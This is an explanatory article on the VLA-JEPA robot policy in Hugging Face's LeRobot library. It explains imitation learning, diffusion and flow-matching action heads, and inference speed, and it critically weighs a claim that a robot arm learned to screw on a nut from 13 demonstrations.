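# VLA-JEPA in LeRobot and the claim of learning a robot task from 13 demonstrations

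## What are LeRobot, a robot policy and a vision-language-action model?

LeRobot is an open-source software library for training robots by example. It comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models and datasets for download. In June 2026 the library gained VLA-JEPA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The accompanying video showed a small robot arm doing a task after training on 13 recordings of a person doing it. One user recalled that a diffusion policy, a different kind of model, had needed 100 recordings for a similar task. The significance of that comparison depends on how each kind of model works and how much it has learned before training on the recordings.

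### Learning from demonstrations

A *policy* is the trained program that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. For traditional robots, engineers instead write separate modules for perception, planning and control and tune each by hand. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026), the paper describing the library, criticizes this design because errors build up from module to module and because it transfers poorly to new settings. A learned policy replaces these modules with one neural network that takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs motor commands.

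The usual way to train one is imitation learning. A person steers the arm through the task by remote control (teleoperation) while a computer records the cameras and the joints. Each recording is called a *demonstration*, "trajectory" or "episode". Many setups use two arms of similar build. The person moves the "leader" by hand, and the "follower" copies it joint by joint to do the task. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) describes a typical small rig, with one camera facing the table, another on the gripper, and an arm with five joints plus the gripper. Thirty times a second, the computer stores two images, six numbers for where the arm is and six for where the operator wants it to go. The paper's demonstrations average 514 of these snapshots.

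*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) records the leader's joint positions as the "action", not the follower's, because the follower's positions alone don't show how hard the operator is squeezing. When the operator squeezes a battery, the follower's fingers stop at its surface while the leader's keep closing, and the gap between the two determines how hard the motors push.

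Training is then ordinary supervised learning. The network receives a snapshot and outputs an action, and training adjusts its weights to bring that action closer to the operator's. This basic form of the method is called behavioural cloning. Nobody has to write a formula that scores success, and the robot does not have to find the solution by trial and error, as it might in reinforcement learning.

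The weakness of this approach is that errors compound. A slightly wrong movement puts the arm in a position slightly different from any in the demonstrations. The network has less relevant training data for that position, so its next movement is likely to be worse, and within a few seconds the gripper may miss the object entirely.

### Policies trained from scratch on one task

Zhao and colleagues designed ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) to address this weakness. ACT is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and it predicts a sequence of upcoming actions at once, called an *action chunk*. At 50 actions per second, a ten-second task takes 500 separate decisions if the policy makes them one at a time, but only five with chunks of 100, so the policy has far fewer chances to drift. In simulation, success rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of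 100, then fell slightly with longer chunks. Chunks also help with pauses. If the operator paused partway through a demonstration, a single image of the motionless arm doesn't show whether the pause has just begun or is about to end, and a policy that decides step by step can get stuck there.

ACT is small, with about 80 million adjustable weights in the original version. Zhao and colleagues train a new copy for each task, which takes about five hours on one consumer graphics card.

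A *diffusion policy* also outputs a sequence of actions, but it gets there by a stranger route, borrowed from image generators. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, begin with pure random numbers in the shape of an action sequence. The network receives this noise together with the latest camera images and estimates which part of it is noise. The program subtracts some of that estimate, adds a small amount of fresh randomness, and repeats. After enough rounds, a usable movement remains. One round looks like this:

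$$A_t^{k-1} = \alpha\left(A_t^{k} - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O_t, A_t^{k}, k) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)\right)$$

Here $A_t^{k}$ is the action sequence at time $t$ with $k$ rounds left, $O_t$ stands for the recent observations, $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's noise estimate, and the last term is fresh random noise. The constants $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ follow a fixed schedule. To train the network, the program takes an action sequence that a human operator performed, adds noise of a known size, and penalises the network for the squared error in its estimate.

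Starting from a random point and refining it over several rounds helps when a situation has more than one right answer. In an example from Chi and colleagues, an arm has to push a T-shaped block from the far side and can go round it to the left or the right. Some demonstrations go left and others go right. A network trained with a squared-error penalty to output a single best guess tends towards the average of the two, which runs straight into the block. In a diffusion policy, the random starting point tips the process towards one side, and the later rounds settle on it. The policy then executes only the first part of the sequence before it takes a new observation and replans. On a physical robot, Chi and colleagues needed ten rounds per sequence, which took about a tenth of a second on a 2020-era graphics card.

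Standard ACT and diffusion policies take no written instructions. Only the demonstrations specify the task, so a new task needs new recordings and new training. Cadene and colleagues note that ACT needs retraining even when the conditions of the same task change.

"From scratch" is used slightly loosely in this field. These policies start without any training on robot data, but the part that processes images may already be trained. In the original diffusion policy, that part started from random weights. In the LeRobot versions of ACT and the diffusion policy that Cowling trained, it started from weights already trained to recognise objects in photographs.

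### Vision-language-action models and pretraining

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) starts from a network already trained on large collections of images and text. Its developers add an output for robot actions and continue training on recordings from many tasks and often many robots. This general stage is called *pretraining*. They then publish the weights as a *checkpoint*, which a user *fine-tunes*, or trains further, on a few demonstrations of one task. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review of the field, most VLAs learn by the same supervised imitation as the smaller policies, from images, instructions and actions recorded together.

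*$\pi_0$* (2024) introduced a well-known vision-language-action model by training an existing vision-language network on its own recordings of 68 tasks on 7 robot configurations, plus a public collection covering 22 robots. The model could follow commands phrased like ordinary speech and do many things at what the paper calls "rudimentary proficiency". For harder tasks, it was fine-tuned on carefully chosen demonstrations. It produces actions by *flow matching*, a close relative of diffusion that trains a network to turn random noise into a valid action sequence in a few steps. VLA-JEPA belongs to the same broad family, but it is also trained to predict how the scene will change.

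So a diffusion policy and a VLA differ mostly in their training before the user's first demonstration, and little in how they turn noise into the final movement.

Pretraining is meant to reduce the number of demonstrations a robot needs to learn a new task. A network with random weights has to learn everything from the demonstrations: what a cup looks like from two cameras in changing light, how joint angles relate to the gripper's position, and which movement the task calls for. A hundred short recordings from one table contain limited information about the first two. If the network has already learned much of this from other people's data, it needs the new demonstrations only to learn the task and adapt to the particular robot, so fewer should be enough.

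Chi and colleagues' experiments give some direct evidence for part of this. On one simulated task, they tried different networks for the image-processing part of their policy. With a large vision network, the policy succeeded 22% of the time when the network started from random weights and 98% when it started from pretrained weights and was fine-tuned. With a much smaller network, the success rates were 94% from random weights and 92% with pretraining. This result matters for VLAs because they are large. In LeRobot, $\pi_0$ has 3.5 billion weights, compared with 263 million for the diffusion policy and 52 million for ACT. A network as large as $\pi_0$ probably needs pretraining to learn from a handful of demonstrations at all. Only a test on the same task can show whether it would then beat a small network trained on the same demonstrations.

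Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* that pretrained VLAs still need fine-tuning to adapt to each robot's build, its surroundings and the spatial layout of the task. Although a vision-language model can describe a photograph it has never seen, a VLA usually cannot control an unfamiliar robot arm without further training.

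Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, fine-tuned pretrained policies on a single demonstration. Before this, the policies failed on many new tasks. Afterwards, the arm attempted roughly the right thing, but on some tasks it finished only 2 to 5% of the time. To improve on that, they had to add about six hours of trial-and-error practice on their physical two-armed robot. The result fits the argument for pretraining quite well, since one demonstration was enough to point the policy at the task, but it also shows that an arm can head for the right object and still rarely complete the job.

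### LeRobot and the arms people use with it

LeRobot dates from 2024. As of late November 2026, its latest release is version 0.7.0, published on 5 November according to Hugging Face's *LeRobot* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The library covers everything from motor control to training, and Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* recommends that newcomers start with the ACT policy.

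Much of LeRobot's usefulness comes from a shared file format, LeRobotDataset, which stores camera footage as ordinary video, joint positions and actions as synchronised tables, and a written description of the task. Before this, laboratories published recordings in incompatible formats. By September 2025, Cadene and colleagues counted more than 16,000 public datasets in the format from over 2,200 contributors. SmolVLA, a compact VLA in the library, was pretrained on some of these community-recorded datasets.

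Over half of the datasets come from two cheap arms, the SO-100 and its successor, the SO-101. Cadene and colleagues report about 137,000 episodes in some 9,100 datasets from these arms, an average of 15 per dataset. Many of those datasets are probably tests or practice runs, and some are recordings of trained policies, because LeRobot's older tutorial had users save their evaluations in the same format. Still, small collections are normal among owners of these arms. The Franka Panda, an expensive arm common in research laboratories, averaged over 1,500 episodes per dataset.

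Users work through four commands, which Hugging Face's *Cheat sheet* lists in order. `lerobot-teleoperate` lets a person drive the arm, and `lerobot-record` saves the demonstrations. `lerobot-train` builds a new policy if the user names a type, such as `act` or `diffusion`, or fine-tunes an existing one if the user gives the path of a checkpoint. Switching from a single-task policy to a pretrained VLA may therefore require changing only one argument, though the larger model needs a bigger graphics card. `lerobot-rollout` runs the trained policy on the robot, with the cameras set up as they were during recording. This command arrived with Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), the July release that also included VLA-JEPA. Before then, users ran their policies with `lerobot-record`.

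The SO-101 is partly 3D-printed and costs about €225 to build. ALOHA, the two-armed research system on which Zhao and colleagues developed ACT, costs around €21,000. ROBOTIS's OMX, a leader and follower pair, is another entry-level option. ROBOTIS's *OMX Leader and Follower Bundle* page describes it as made for imitation learning and compatible with LeRobot. The company's American shop lists ROBOTIS's *OMX-AI [US]* bundle at $343.85, without a camera.

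### Why the number of demonstrations matters

With hardware this cheap, the operator's time is the scarce resource. Cowling's demonstrations of picking up a ball and putting it in a basket lasted 17 seconds on average, excluding resets. After every recording, someone has to put the objects back, usually in a new place, and occasionally discard a failed attempt. Zhao and colleagues report that 10 to 20 minutes of recorded data took them 30 to 60 minutes to collect. LeRobot's older tutorial, Hugging Face's *Imitation Learning on Real-World Robots*, sets default limits of 60 seconds for each demonstration and 60 for each reset, though the operator can end either early with a key press.

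| Demonstrations | Recording only, at 17 seconds each | With resets and mistakes, at three times that | At the tutorial's full default limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 4 minutes | 11 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 50 | 14 minutes | 43 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 100 | 28 minutes | 1 hour 25 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |

By the middle estimate, recording 13 demonstrations instead of 100 would save a little over an hour. That is modest for one task, but it adds up for anyone who wants the arm to do twenty tasks or who has to record again each time the table moves.

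Demonstrations also have to cover the situations the robot will meet. For the simple task of grasping an object and dropping it in a bin, the Hugging Face tutorial suggests at least 50 demonstrations, with ten for each place the object might start. At that rate, 13 would cover one starting place and part of a second.

The number of demonstrations also doesn't determine how often a policy succeeds. Zhao and colleagues recorded 50 demonstrations for each of five physical tasks, and ACT succeeded in 64 to 96% of trials. They recorded 100 for a sixth task, threading one end of a velcro cable tie through a loop in the other, and ACT succeeded in 20% of trials.

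## What was released in June 2026, and what did the 13-demonstration video show?

VLA-JEPA reached LeRobot about four months after Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) described the model in *VLA-JEPA*, a paper dated 17 February. The nine authors work at seven Chinese institutions, including the University of Science and Technology of China, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tsinghua University and the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, which funded the work.

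Sun and colleagues studied how a robot can learn from ordinary video. Footage of people handling objects is plentiful, while recordings from robots are expensive to make. They argue that earlier methods of learning from this footage tended to pick up whatever changed most in the picture, often the lighting or a shaking camera, and missed what the hand was doing to the object. To address this, they train the policy together with a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next. They pretrained the combined model on 220,000 clips of people and 76,000 robot demonstrations.

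They did not test how few demonstrations a new task needs. For their experiments on a physical robot, they recorded 100 demonstrations spread over three pick-and-place tasks, using a Franka Research 3 laboratory arm, and the paper's main experiments never vary that number. (It is a coincidence that the later comparison with a diffusion policy also involves 100 demonstrations.)

### From the paper to LeRobot

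The team put its code and weights online under the account name ginwind. Its Hugging Face repository, *VLA-JEPA*, has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify the files, including commercially. By 12 February the repository had folders for two checkpoints. "Pretrain" was the general model, and "LIBERO" was a version fine-tuned on a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks of that name.

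LeRobot could not load these files directly, so Maxime Ellerbach, a member of the LeRobot organisation on Hugging Face, rewrote the model in the library's own code and converted the weights to match. By late May, Ellerbach's *VLA-JEPA* collection contained three converted checkpoints of about 3 billion weights each: the two above and a third for SimplerEnv, another simulated benchmark. By 31 May, LeRobot's own Hugging Face account also had a copy of the LIBERO checkpoint, still without a description.

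LeRobot's developers merged the port on 5 June as contribution number 3568, according to the log in *sig_lerobot*, a GitCode mirror of the library's code from 6 June. Contributions are numbered in order, and number 3570 went in around 12 May, so Ellerbach must have opened this one by then and spent at least three weeks on it. The log also lists ginwind as a co-author, which means someone from the original team helped.

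Some entries in the log describe bugs in the port. In an early version, the world model's prediction error did not reach the rest of the network during training, so the model would have lost the signal that distinguishes it from other policies. Later, the converted LIBERO checkpoint succeeded less often than it should have. Ellerbach traced this to how the new code read the vision-language network's output, and after the fix the simulated results were "as expected". Other entries deal with robots that have a different number of joints than the robots in the pretraining data.

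### The announcement and the nut

LeRobot announced the VLA-JEPA port on X around 6 June. Backlist's *VLA-JEPA just dropped in LeRobot* (2026), part of an automated daily selection of posts, lists the announcement under that date. LeRobot's team said the model learns which action to take and also uses a world model to learn how actions change the scene. They called it the first world model ported to LeRobot. That is true only of recent, large world models, because since 2024 the library had included TD-MPC, a reinforcement-learning method that plans with a small learned model of its task.

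The attached video showed a robot arm picking up a red nut and screwing it on. According to the post, LeRobot had fine-tuned the policy on 13 examples, and the policy was running in real time on an NVIDIA DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work. "Real time" means the computer works out the next movements fast enough to keep the arm going.

The newsletter topicqueue covered the release that week in *train with a world model ship without* and gave slightly different details. It reported that the fine-tuning took place on the DGX Spark, so the machine may have done both jobs. It also reported that the policy ran at ten cycles a second on an RTX 3080, a gaming graphics card from 2020, using less than 6 GB of the card's memory. If so, many hobbyists already own a computer that can run the policy, though training it takes more memory.

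The arm was a ROBOTIS OMX. Its follower has five joints and a gripper, weighs 560 grams and reaches 40 centimetres. ROBOTIS rates it for loads of 250 grams in its normal range and 100 grams at full stretch. It differs greatly from the Franka arm on which Sun and colleagues tested their model, and its commands have one fewer number than those in the pretraining data. The 13 demonstrations therefore had to teach the policy to control a new arm as well as to perform a new task.

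Screwing on a nut also demands more precision than putting a block in a bin. The nut has to sit level and centred before the thread catches, and it jams if the arm starts to turn it at a slant. A block dropped a centimetre off target usually still lands in the bin. Learning this task from 13 recordings would be a good result for a pretrained policy on an unfamiliar, inexpensive arm.

A user who had recorded nearly 800 demonstrations of a task with toy ducks replied to the post, evidently surprised by the difference. Ellerbach answered that the nut and its target had been in mostly the same places throughout, so the 13 demonstrations varied little.

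Hugging Face's *Remove Orange Duck (TsFile)* describes a public duck dataset with 72 demonstrations that average about 30 seconds each. At that length, recording 800 demonstrations would take between six and seven hours, excluding the time needed to put the ducks back.

This qualification makes 13 demonstrations much less surprising. If the nut starts in nearly the same spot every time, the policy can succeed by repeating one path with small corrections, without having to locate the nut in the image and plan a route to it. Thirteen demonstrations for roughly one starting place is close to the Hugging Face tutorial's rule of ten per place, though the robot still has to get the nut onto its thread.

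### What the post left out

LeRobot's post doesn't include a success rate or the number of trials. Hugging Face's *VLA-JEPA* documentation page lists both for the same port in simulation, with results from 400 trials on LIBERO, but has nothing about the nut or the OMX.

Without a count of attempts, a video of a success doesn't show how reliable the policy is. A policy that succeeds in only 30% of trials has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and a video of that success would look much the same as one from a policy that almost never fails. Nothing suggests that LeRobot picked a lucky take, but the post doesn't rule it out.

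A success rate would also need a definition of success. For example, the nut could count as screwed on when it rests on the thread, or only after a full turn. In the same issue, topicqueue summarised an essay in which Aaron Prather argues that nobody can compare demos of robot dexterity, because laboratories don't share definitions of a grasp or of success, or test under the same conditions.

### Where the figure of 100 came from

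The figure used for comparison also came from a reply. In June 2026, Asuka Zheng recalled training a diffusion policy on a similar task with the same setup in early 2025, using 100 demonstrations.

Zheng was recalling an earlier project in a comment under a social media post. The comment left out details needed for a comparison, such as how often the older policy succeeded, how far the objects moved between recordings, and whether Zheng had first tried fewer recordings. Nobody trained the two policies on the same recordings.

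The aggregator Digg then collected the posts under a headline that presented Zheng's recollection as a general comparison of the two methods. Readers could easily mistake it for a measured result showing that VLA-JEPA needs about an eighth of the data. The only evidence for the ratio is one video by the people who ported the model and one user's memory of a similar task from the year before.

Some readers immediately had doubts, and one asked whether a policy trained on so few examples would still work if the nut or camera moved or the lighting changed. Ellerbach's reply about the fixed positions implies that the video could not show this, since the arm mostly faced the situation it had trained on.

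The topicqueue issue also described new evidence that this worry is serious, from the paper that had just won the robot learning prize at ICRA, a large robotics conference that ended on 5 June. The paper reports that when a test keeps the surroundings fixed, policies can rely on background cues that reveal the camera's position. They do well in that test but fail from a new viewpoint. Giving the policy the camera's position explicitly reduced the problem for ACT, the diffusion policy and SmolVLA. A nut that stays in one place gives a policy plenty of opportunity to take similar shortcuts.

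VLA-JEPA needs its world model only for training, so a user can leave it out when running the robot. The newsletter topicqueue thought this pattern would be easy for others to adopt, provided that it "holds up on hardware outside the announcement".

### LeRobot v0.6.0 and the following months

People could use the port from 5 June if they installed LeRobot from source. Version 0.6.0, released on 7 July, was the first regular release to include it. In the release announcement, Hugging Face presented VLA-JEPA as one of three new policies with world models and did not mention the nut video. It introduced the three policies with the open question "do world models actually help robot policies?"

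The three policies differ mainly in how much they predict while the robot is running, and LingBot-VA predicts the most. It predicts a short stretch of video together with the actions. After the arm moves, it uses the real camera images to predict the next stretch. A user can save the predicted video and compare it with what happened. Running LingBot-VA requires a graphics card with 24 to 32 GB of memory.

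FastWAM contains a video-generating network of about 5 billion weights. It learns to generate future video during training, but on the robot it skips that step and produces actions directly. VLA-JEPA also skips its predictions on the robot. It takes less compute to train than FastWAM because it predicts only a compressed numerical description of future frames instead of generating images.

The same release included MolmoAct2, a policy from the Allen Institute for AI that might spare some users from recording even 13 demonstrations. It comes with a checkpoint for the popular SO-100 and SO-101 arms that Hugging Face says can run without fine-tuning. The example instruction is to pick up a red cube, a much easier task than the one with the nut, and Hugging Face gives no success rate for this either. Ellerbach had also been trying MolmoAct2 on the OMX, and in late May Ellerbach's account published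 a version of it with "omx_multicubes" in the name.

People took up VLA-JEPA, and by late August the pages of 56 models on Hugging Face cited *VLA-JEPA* (2026). That count includes LeRobot's own converted checkpoints, and a citation is not evidence that a model works.

A test by ROBOTIS, which makes the arm in the video, is more informative. In a summer forum post, *Running Next-Generation LeRobot Policies using lerobot-robot-ros2-zenoh SDK*, the company described training VLA-JEPA, FastWAM, MolmoAct2 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 on the same recordings and running them on the OMY, another of its arms. GR00T performed best and most steadily. ROBOTIS didn't say how VLA-JEPA ranked among the other three or give any success rates.

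A forum reader asked how many trials each policy got, because with a few dozen trials the difference between two neighbouring policies is usually within the range of chance. The reader also asked whether ROBOTIS had fixed the random numbers that several of these policies start from, and how often a person controlling the same arm remotely completed the tasks. The person's success rate would show how much of the failure comes from the arm and the task rather than the policy.

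## How does VLA-JEPA turn an image and an instruction into movement?

VLA-JEPA repeatedly takes the latest camera images, the written instruction and the arm's current position, and returns the arm's next seven actions. Its *backbone*, Qwen3-VL-2B, is a vision-language network from the Chinese company Alibaba that interprets the images and the instruction. A much smaller network, the *action head*, turns the backbone's output into motor commands.

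### From the camera to seven actions

Sun and colleagues first shrink each camera image to 224 by 224 pixels. The backbone cuts the image into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, then merges each block of four neighbours, leaving 49 *tokens* per image. A token is a list of numbers that represents one piece of the input. The words of the instruction become tokens too.

Two groups of extra tokens follow, all of them placeholders for the backbone to fill in. The first group has 24 *latent action tokens*. Training shapes their outputs to describe how the scene will change. The second group is a single action token repeated 32 times. Sun and colleagues chose 24 and 32 because those numbers worked best in their trials.

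The order of the tokens matters because each token in the backbone can use information only from itself and the tokens before it. The action tokens come last, so their outputs can combine the images, the instruction and the latent action tokens. The backbone processes all the tokens in one pass and generates no text. Some other VLAs generate their commands one token at a time, with a full pass for each.

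The 32 filled-in action tokens, which Sun and colleagues call $z_a$, then go to the action head, a diffusion transformer that turns noise into data over several rounds. It also receives eight numbers describing the arm's current state and a block of random numbers with the same shape as its output. Half of its 16 layers use the backbone's output, and the other half adjust the seven actions in relation to one another.

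The result is an *action chunk* of seven actions with seven numbers each. In the pretrained model, three of the numbers shift the gripper, three rotate it, and one opens or closes it. The head outputs numbers on a scale from 0 to 1, which the program converts back to physical units. For example, if the steps in the training data ranged from -2 to +2 centimetres, an output of 0.3 would mean a move of -0.8 centimetres. By default, LeRobot also sets the gripper's number to fully open or fully closed.

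The sources differ on the head's width, the number of values that represent each token inside it. Sun and colleagues list 1,024, while Hugging Face's documentation gives 768, split across 12 attention heads of 64 each. Both figures probably describe the same network. vrfai's Hugging Face page for a C++ version of the model, *VLA-JEPA - LIBERO (GGUF for vla.cpp)*, lists 768 inside the layers and 1,024 at the output. Sun and colleagues also report 12 attention heads, which divide 768 evenly but not 1,024.

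### Flow matching

The action head produces its 49 numbers by *flow matching*. In training, the program takes a chunk $a$ that a person demonstrated and a chunk $\varepsilon$ of random numbers. It picks a time $t$ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

$$a_t = (1-t)\,\varepsilon + t\,a$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $t=1$ it is the demonstrated movement. In between, it travels along a straight line at a constant velocity, which is the derivative with respect to $t$:

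$$\frac{da_t}{dt} = a - \varepsilon$$

The head receives the mixture $a_t$, the time $t$ and the backbone's output $z_a$, and it has to estimate this velocity. Training penalises the squared error of the estimate $v_\theta$, averaged over demonstrations, noise and times:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FM}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert v_\theta(a_t, t \mid z_a) - (a-\varepsilon)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

On the robot there is no demonstrated movement to aim for. The program draws fresh noise, gets a velocity from the head, and follows it for a quarter of the total time. It does this four times:

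$$a_{t+1/4} = a_t + \tfrac{1}{4}\,v_\theta(a_t, t \mid z_a)$$

This is Euler's method, the simplest way to follow a velocity numerically.

One of the 49 numbers might be the command for one joint. If it starts as noise at -0.5 and the right answer is 0.3, the velocity is 0.3 - (-0.5) = 0.8, so each quarter-step adds 0.2. The number goes from -0.5 to -0.3, -0.1, 0.1 and finally 0.3.

All the randomness in VLA-JEPA's output comes from the starting noise, whereas a diffusion policy adds a little more in every round. *Steering Generative Reinforcement Learning into Stable Robotic Controller* (2026) writes policies whose only randomness is the starting noise as $a = G_\theta(s,z)$, a fixed function of the situation $s$ and a random draw $z$. Given the same images, instruction, arm position and starting noise, VLA-JEPA therefore returns the same chunk, apart from rounding. This is why it was sensible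 for the forum reader to ask ROBOTIS about fixing the random numbers.

### Why not predict the movement directly?

A given mixture could have come from more than one demonstrated movement, so the head learns the average velocity of all the movements that could have produced it. That average isn't always exactly right for the movement being generated, so one step isn't always enough.

Take the T-shaped block again, with half of the demonstrations going round it on the left (-1) and half on the right (+1). A single direct prediction $p$ has an average squared error of

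$$\tfrac12(p+1)^2 + \tfrac12(p-1)^2 = p^2 + 1$$

This is smallest at $p=0$, straight into the block.

For flow matching, the ideal velocity in this example has an exact formula. If the current value is $x$ at time $t$, a movement that ends at $a$ must have the velocity $(a-x)/(1-t)$. Averaging over the two possible endpoints, weighted by how likely each is to have produced $x$, gives

$$v(x,t) = \frac{\tanh\!\left(\dfrac{t\,x}{(1-t)^2}\right) - x}{1-t}$$

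The tanh term is the best guess of the endpoint. It is 0 at the start, when nothing favours either side, and it moves towards -1 or +1 as $t$ grows. Four Euler steps from three different starting values give these paths:

| Time | Start at 0.40 | Start at -0.40 | Start at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | -0.40 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | -0.30 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | -0.24 | 0.03 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | -0.35 | 0.05 |
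| 1 | 1.00 | -1.00 | 0.50 |

The first step moves the value toward the middle. At full length, it would land exactly on 0, the same bad answer that direct prediction gives, so flow matching in a single step would be no better here. The later steps move the value to one side. Four steps aren't always enough, as the last column shows. In this example, about one random start in ten ends more than 0.1 short of either side.

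Trained networks don't always follow this ideal. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes an experiment in which an arm could turn a T-shaped block clockwise or counterclockwise. Every training batch contained both directions equally often, but each of ten diffusion policies almost always turned the block in one direction, and that direction varied between training runs. This is harmless if the robot only has to finish the task, since either direction works. But it weakens the idea that these policies succeed because they preserve every option in the demonstrations.

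*Much Ado About Noising* (2025) compared diffusion and flow policies on common imitation-learning benchmarks and found that their advantage comes from computing the movement in steps, not from representing several valid movements. This requires training that supervises the intermediate steps and adds a suitable amount of noise. A simple regression policy with two such steps performed about as well as the flow policies.

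That explanation fits the nut video better than the left-or-right one. The nut and its target were mostly in fixed places, so there was probably little choice of route, but several rounds of correction may help with precision. Diffusion policies also work in rounds, though, so flow matching is little reason to expect VLA-JEPA to need fewer demonstrations.

### Running without the world model

VLA-JEPA uses the world model only during training. Hugging Face describes this as training with a world model "at zero extra inference cost", which is nearly right, although the 24 latent action tokens still take up space in the backbone's input.

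The saving is easiest to see in the file sizes. Hugging Face lists LeRobot's complete checkpoint at about 3 billion weights. The vrfai conversion leaves out the world model and takes up 4.25 GiB. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, that comes to about 2.3 billion weights:

$$\frac{4.25 \times 2^{30}\ \text{bytes}}{2\ \text{bytes per weight}} \approx 2.28 \times 10^9\ \text{weights}$$

The world model therefore accounts for roughly 0.7 billion weights, or about 1.4 GB of memory. In vrfai's test, the smaller version succeeded in all 100 simulated trials, so the robot doesn't seem to need the world model.

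Nearly all of the remaining weights are in the backbone. In *VLA-JEPA Fine-tuned with Unfolding Robotics dataset*, chalkp trained the model to fold shirts with two arms and also counted 2.3 billion weights. Freezing the backbone left 155 million to train, about 7% of the total and roughly the size of the action head.

Given these numbers, topicqueue's figure of less than 6 GB on an RTX 3080 is believable, but only if the world model stays out of the card's memory. The weights of the backbone and head take up about 4.6 GB, which leaves some room for intermediate results. The complete checkpoint would need about 6 GB for its weights alone. LeRobot's `enable_world_model` setting controls whether the world model is included, and it is on by default.

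No primary source confirms the memory figure or speed that topicqueue gave. According to the vrfai page, memory use and latency "have not been measured yet" for vrfai's own version.

### How fast does it have to be?

By default, LeRobot executes all seven actions in a chunk before calling the model again. A typical hobby arm takes 30 actions per second, so a chunk lasts about 0.23 seconds. To keep the arm moving without pauses, the model has to produce a new chunk at least 4.3 times a second.

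The reported speed was 10 Hz, but topicqueue didn't specify whether that meant ten model calls or ten actions per second. If it meant calls, each one takes 0.1 seconds and the model could supply up to 70 actions per second, more than twice what the arm needs. If it meant actions, the arm would move at a third of the speed of a 30 Hz demonstration.

Even at ten model calls a second, the arm may not move smoothly. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between synchronous and asynchronous execution. In synchronous execution, the arm finishes its chunk, stops, and waits for the next one, so a faster model shortens the pauses but can't remove them. If each call takes 0.1 seconds, VLA-JEPA's arm would move for 0.23 seconds and then pause for 0.1, standing still 30% of the time.

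In asynchronous execution, the computer works out the next chunk while the arm is still moving. The 4.3 calls a second are enough only if execution is asynchronous and the arm plays each new chunk from its first action. But the first actions are out of date by the time the chunk is ready, because the model planned them from an image taken before the arm moved on. The schemes that Wen and colleagues tested therefore skip them.

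Skipping expired actions uses up much of a chunk of only seven. At 30 actions per second, if a call takes 0.1 seconds, three actions expire before the chunk arrives. The remaining four are enough to keep the arm moving during the next call, which lasts as long as three actions. If each call took one step longer, only three usable actions would remain to cover a wait of four, and the arm would stop. Smooth motion at this rate therefore requires each call to finish within about 0.1 seconds, so the reported 10 Hz would be only just fast enough.

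A longer chunk relaxes this limit. Jiafei1224, in *VLA-JEPA MolmoAct2 BimanualYAM (3-cam, unfrozen Qwen)*, fine-tuned VLA-JEPA for a pair of arms with chunks of 30 actions, a full second of movement per call. The price is that the arm may act on older images. Wen and colleagues measure this as the average time between taking an image and executing an action based on it. For synchronous execution of $H$ actions per chunk, with a delay of $L$ action steps, it is

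$$\frac{H-1}{2} + L$$

With seven actions and a delay of three steps, the average is six steps, or 0.2 seconds. With all 30 actions of the longer chunk, the average rises to 17.5 steps, or nearly 0.6 seconds.

How much this matters depends on the task. Wen and colleagues tested three other VLAs on simulated tasks with moving objects. At an object speed of 10 centimetres per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds cut success in one task from 71.5% to 40.5%, but in another only from 86.5% to 74%. Old images lowered success in tasks that needed precision, and the pauses did the same in tasks that needed continuous motion. If nothing in the scene moves by itself, a slow model mostly makes the task take longer. The nut in the video presumably stayed still, so the video doesn't show whether the policy could cope with a moving one.

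### What determines the speed

Smaller VLAs are not necessarily faster. In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) timed 18 open VLAs on two small computers suitable for robots. The number of weights explained only 9% of the variation in speed on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor and 15% on an AMD Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 395.

They split each call into seven stages, from preparing the images on the main processor to converting the finished actions back to physical units. Without optional optimisations, generating the actions was the longest stage in 14 of the 19 configurations on the Jetson. Its duration is roughly

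$$T_{\text{action}} \approx N \times t$$

where $N$ is the number of rounds and $t$ the time for one round. A flow-matching model might need four or ten rounds, while a model that writes its commands out as text needs one for every token.

Some of their results on the Jetson, again without optional optimisations, show how little size matters:

| Model | Weights | Time per call | Actions per call | Time per action |
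|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.45 billion | 0.19 s | 50 | 4 ms |
| GR00T N1.7 | 3.1 billion | 0.12 s | 16 | 7 ms |
| FastWAM | 6.0 billion | 0.52 s | 32 | 16 ms |
| MolmoAct2, flow matching | 5.4 billion | 0.55 s | 10 | 55 ms |
| VLA-0 | 3.8 billion | 6.3 s | 8 | 787 ms |

VLA-0 is only slightly larger than GR00T N1.7 but takes 53 times as long per call, because it outputs its actions as 208 separate digits and other tokens. SmolVLA is the smallest model in the table but also takes longer per call than GR00T.

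VLA-JEPA wasn't among the 18 models. GR00T N1.7 is the best stand-in because its backbone also builds on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and feeds a flow-matching head. GR00T took 119 milliseconds per call on the Jetson with four rounds, and each round added about 16 milliseconds. *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor*, from NVIDIA's Jetson AI Lab, gives a similar total of about 126 milliseconds, including 48 for the backbone and 68 for the action head.

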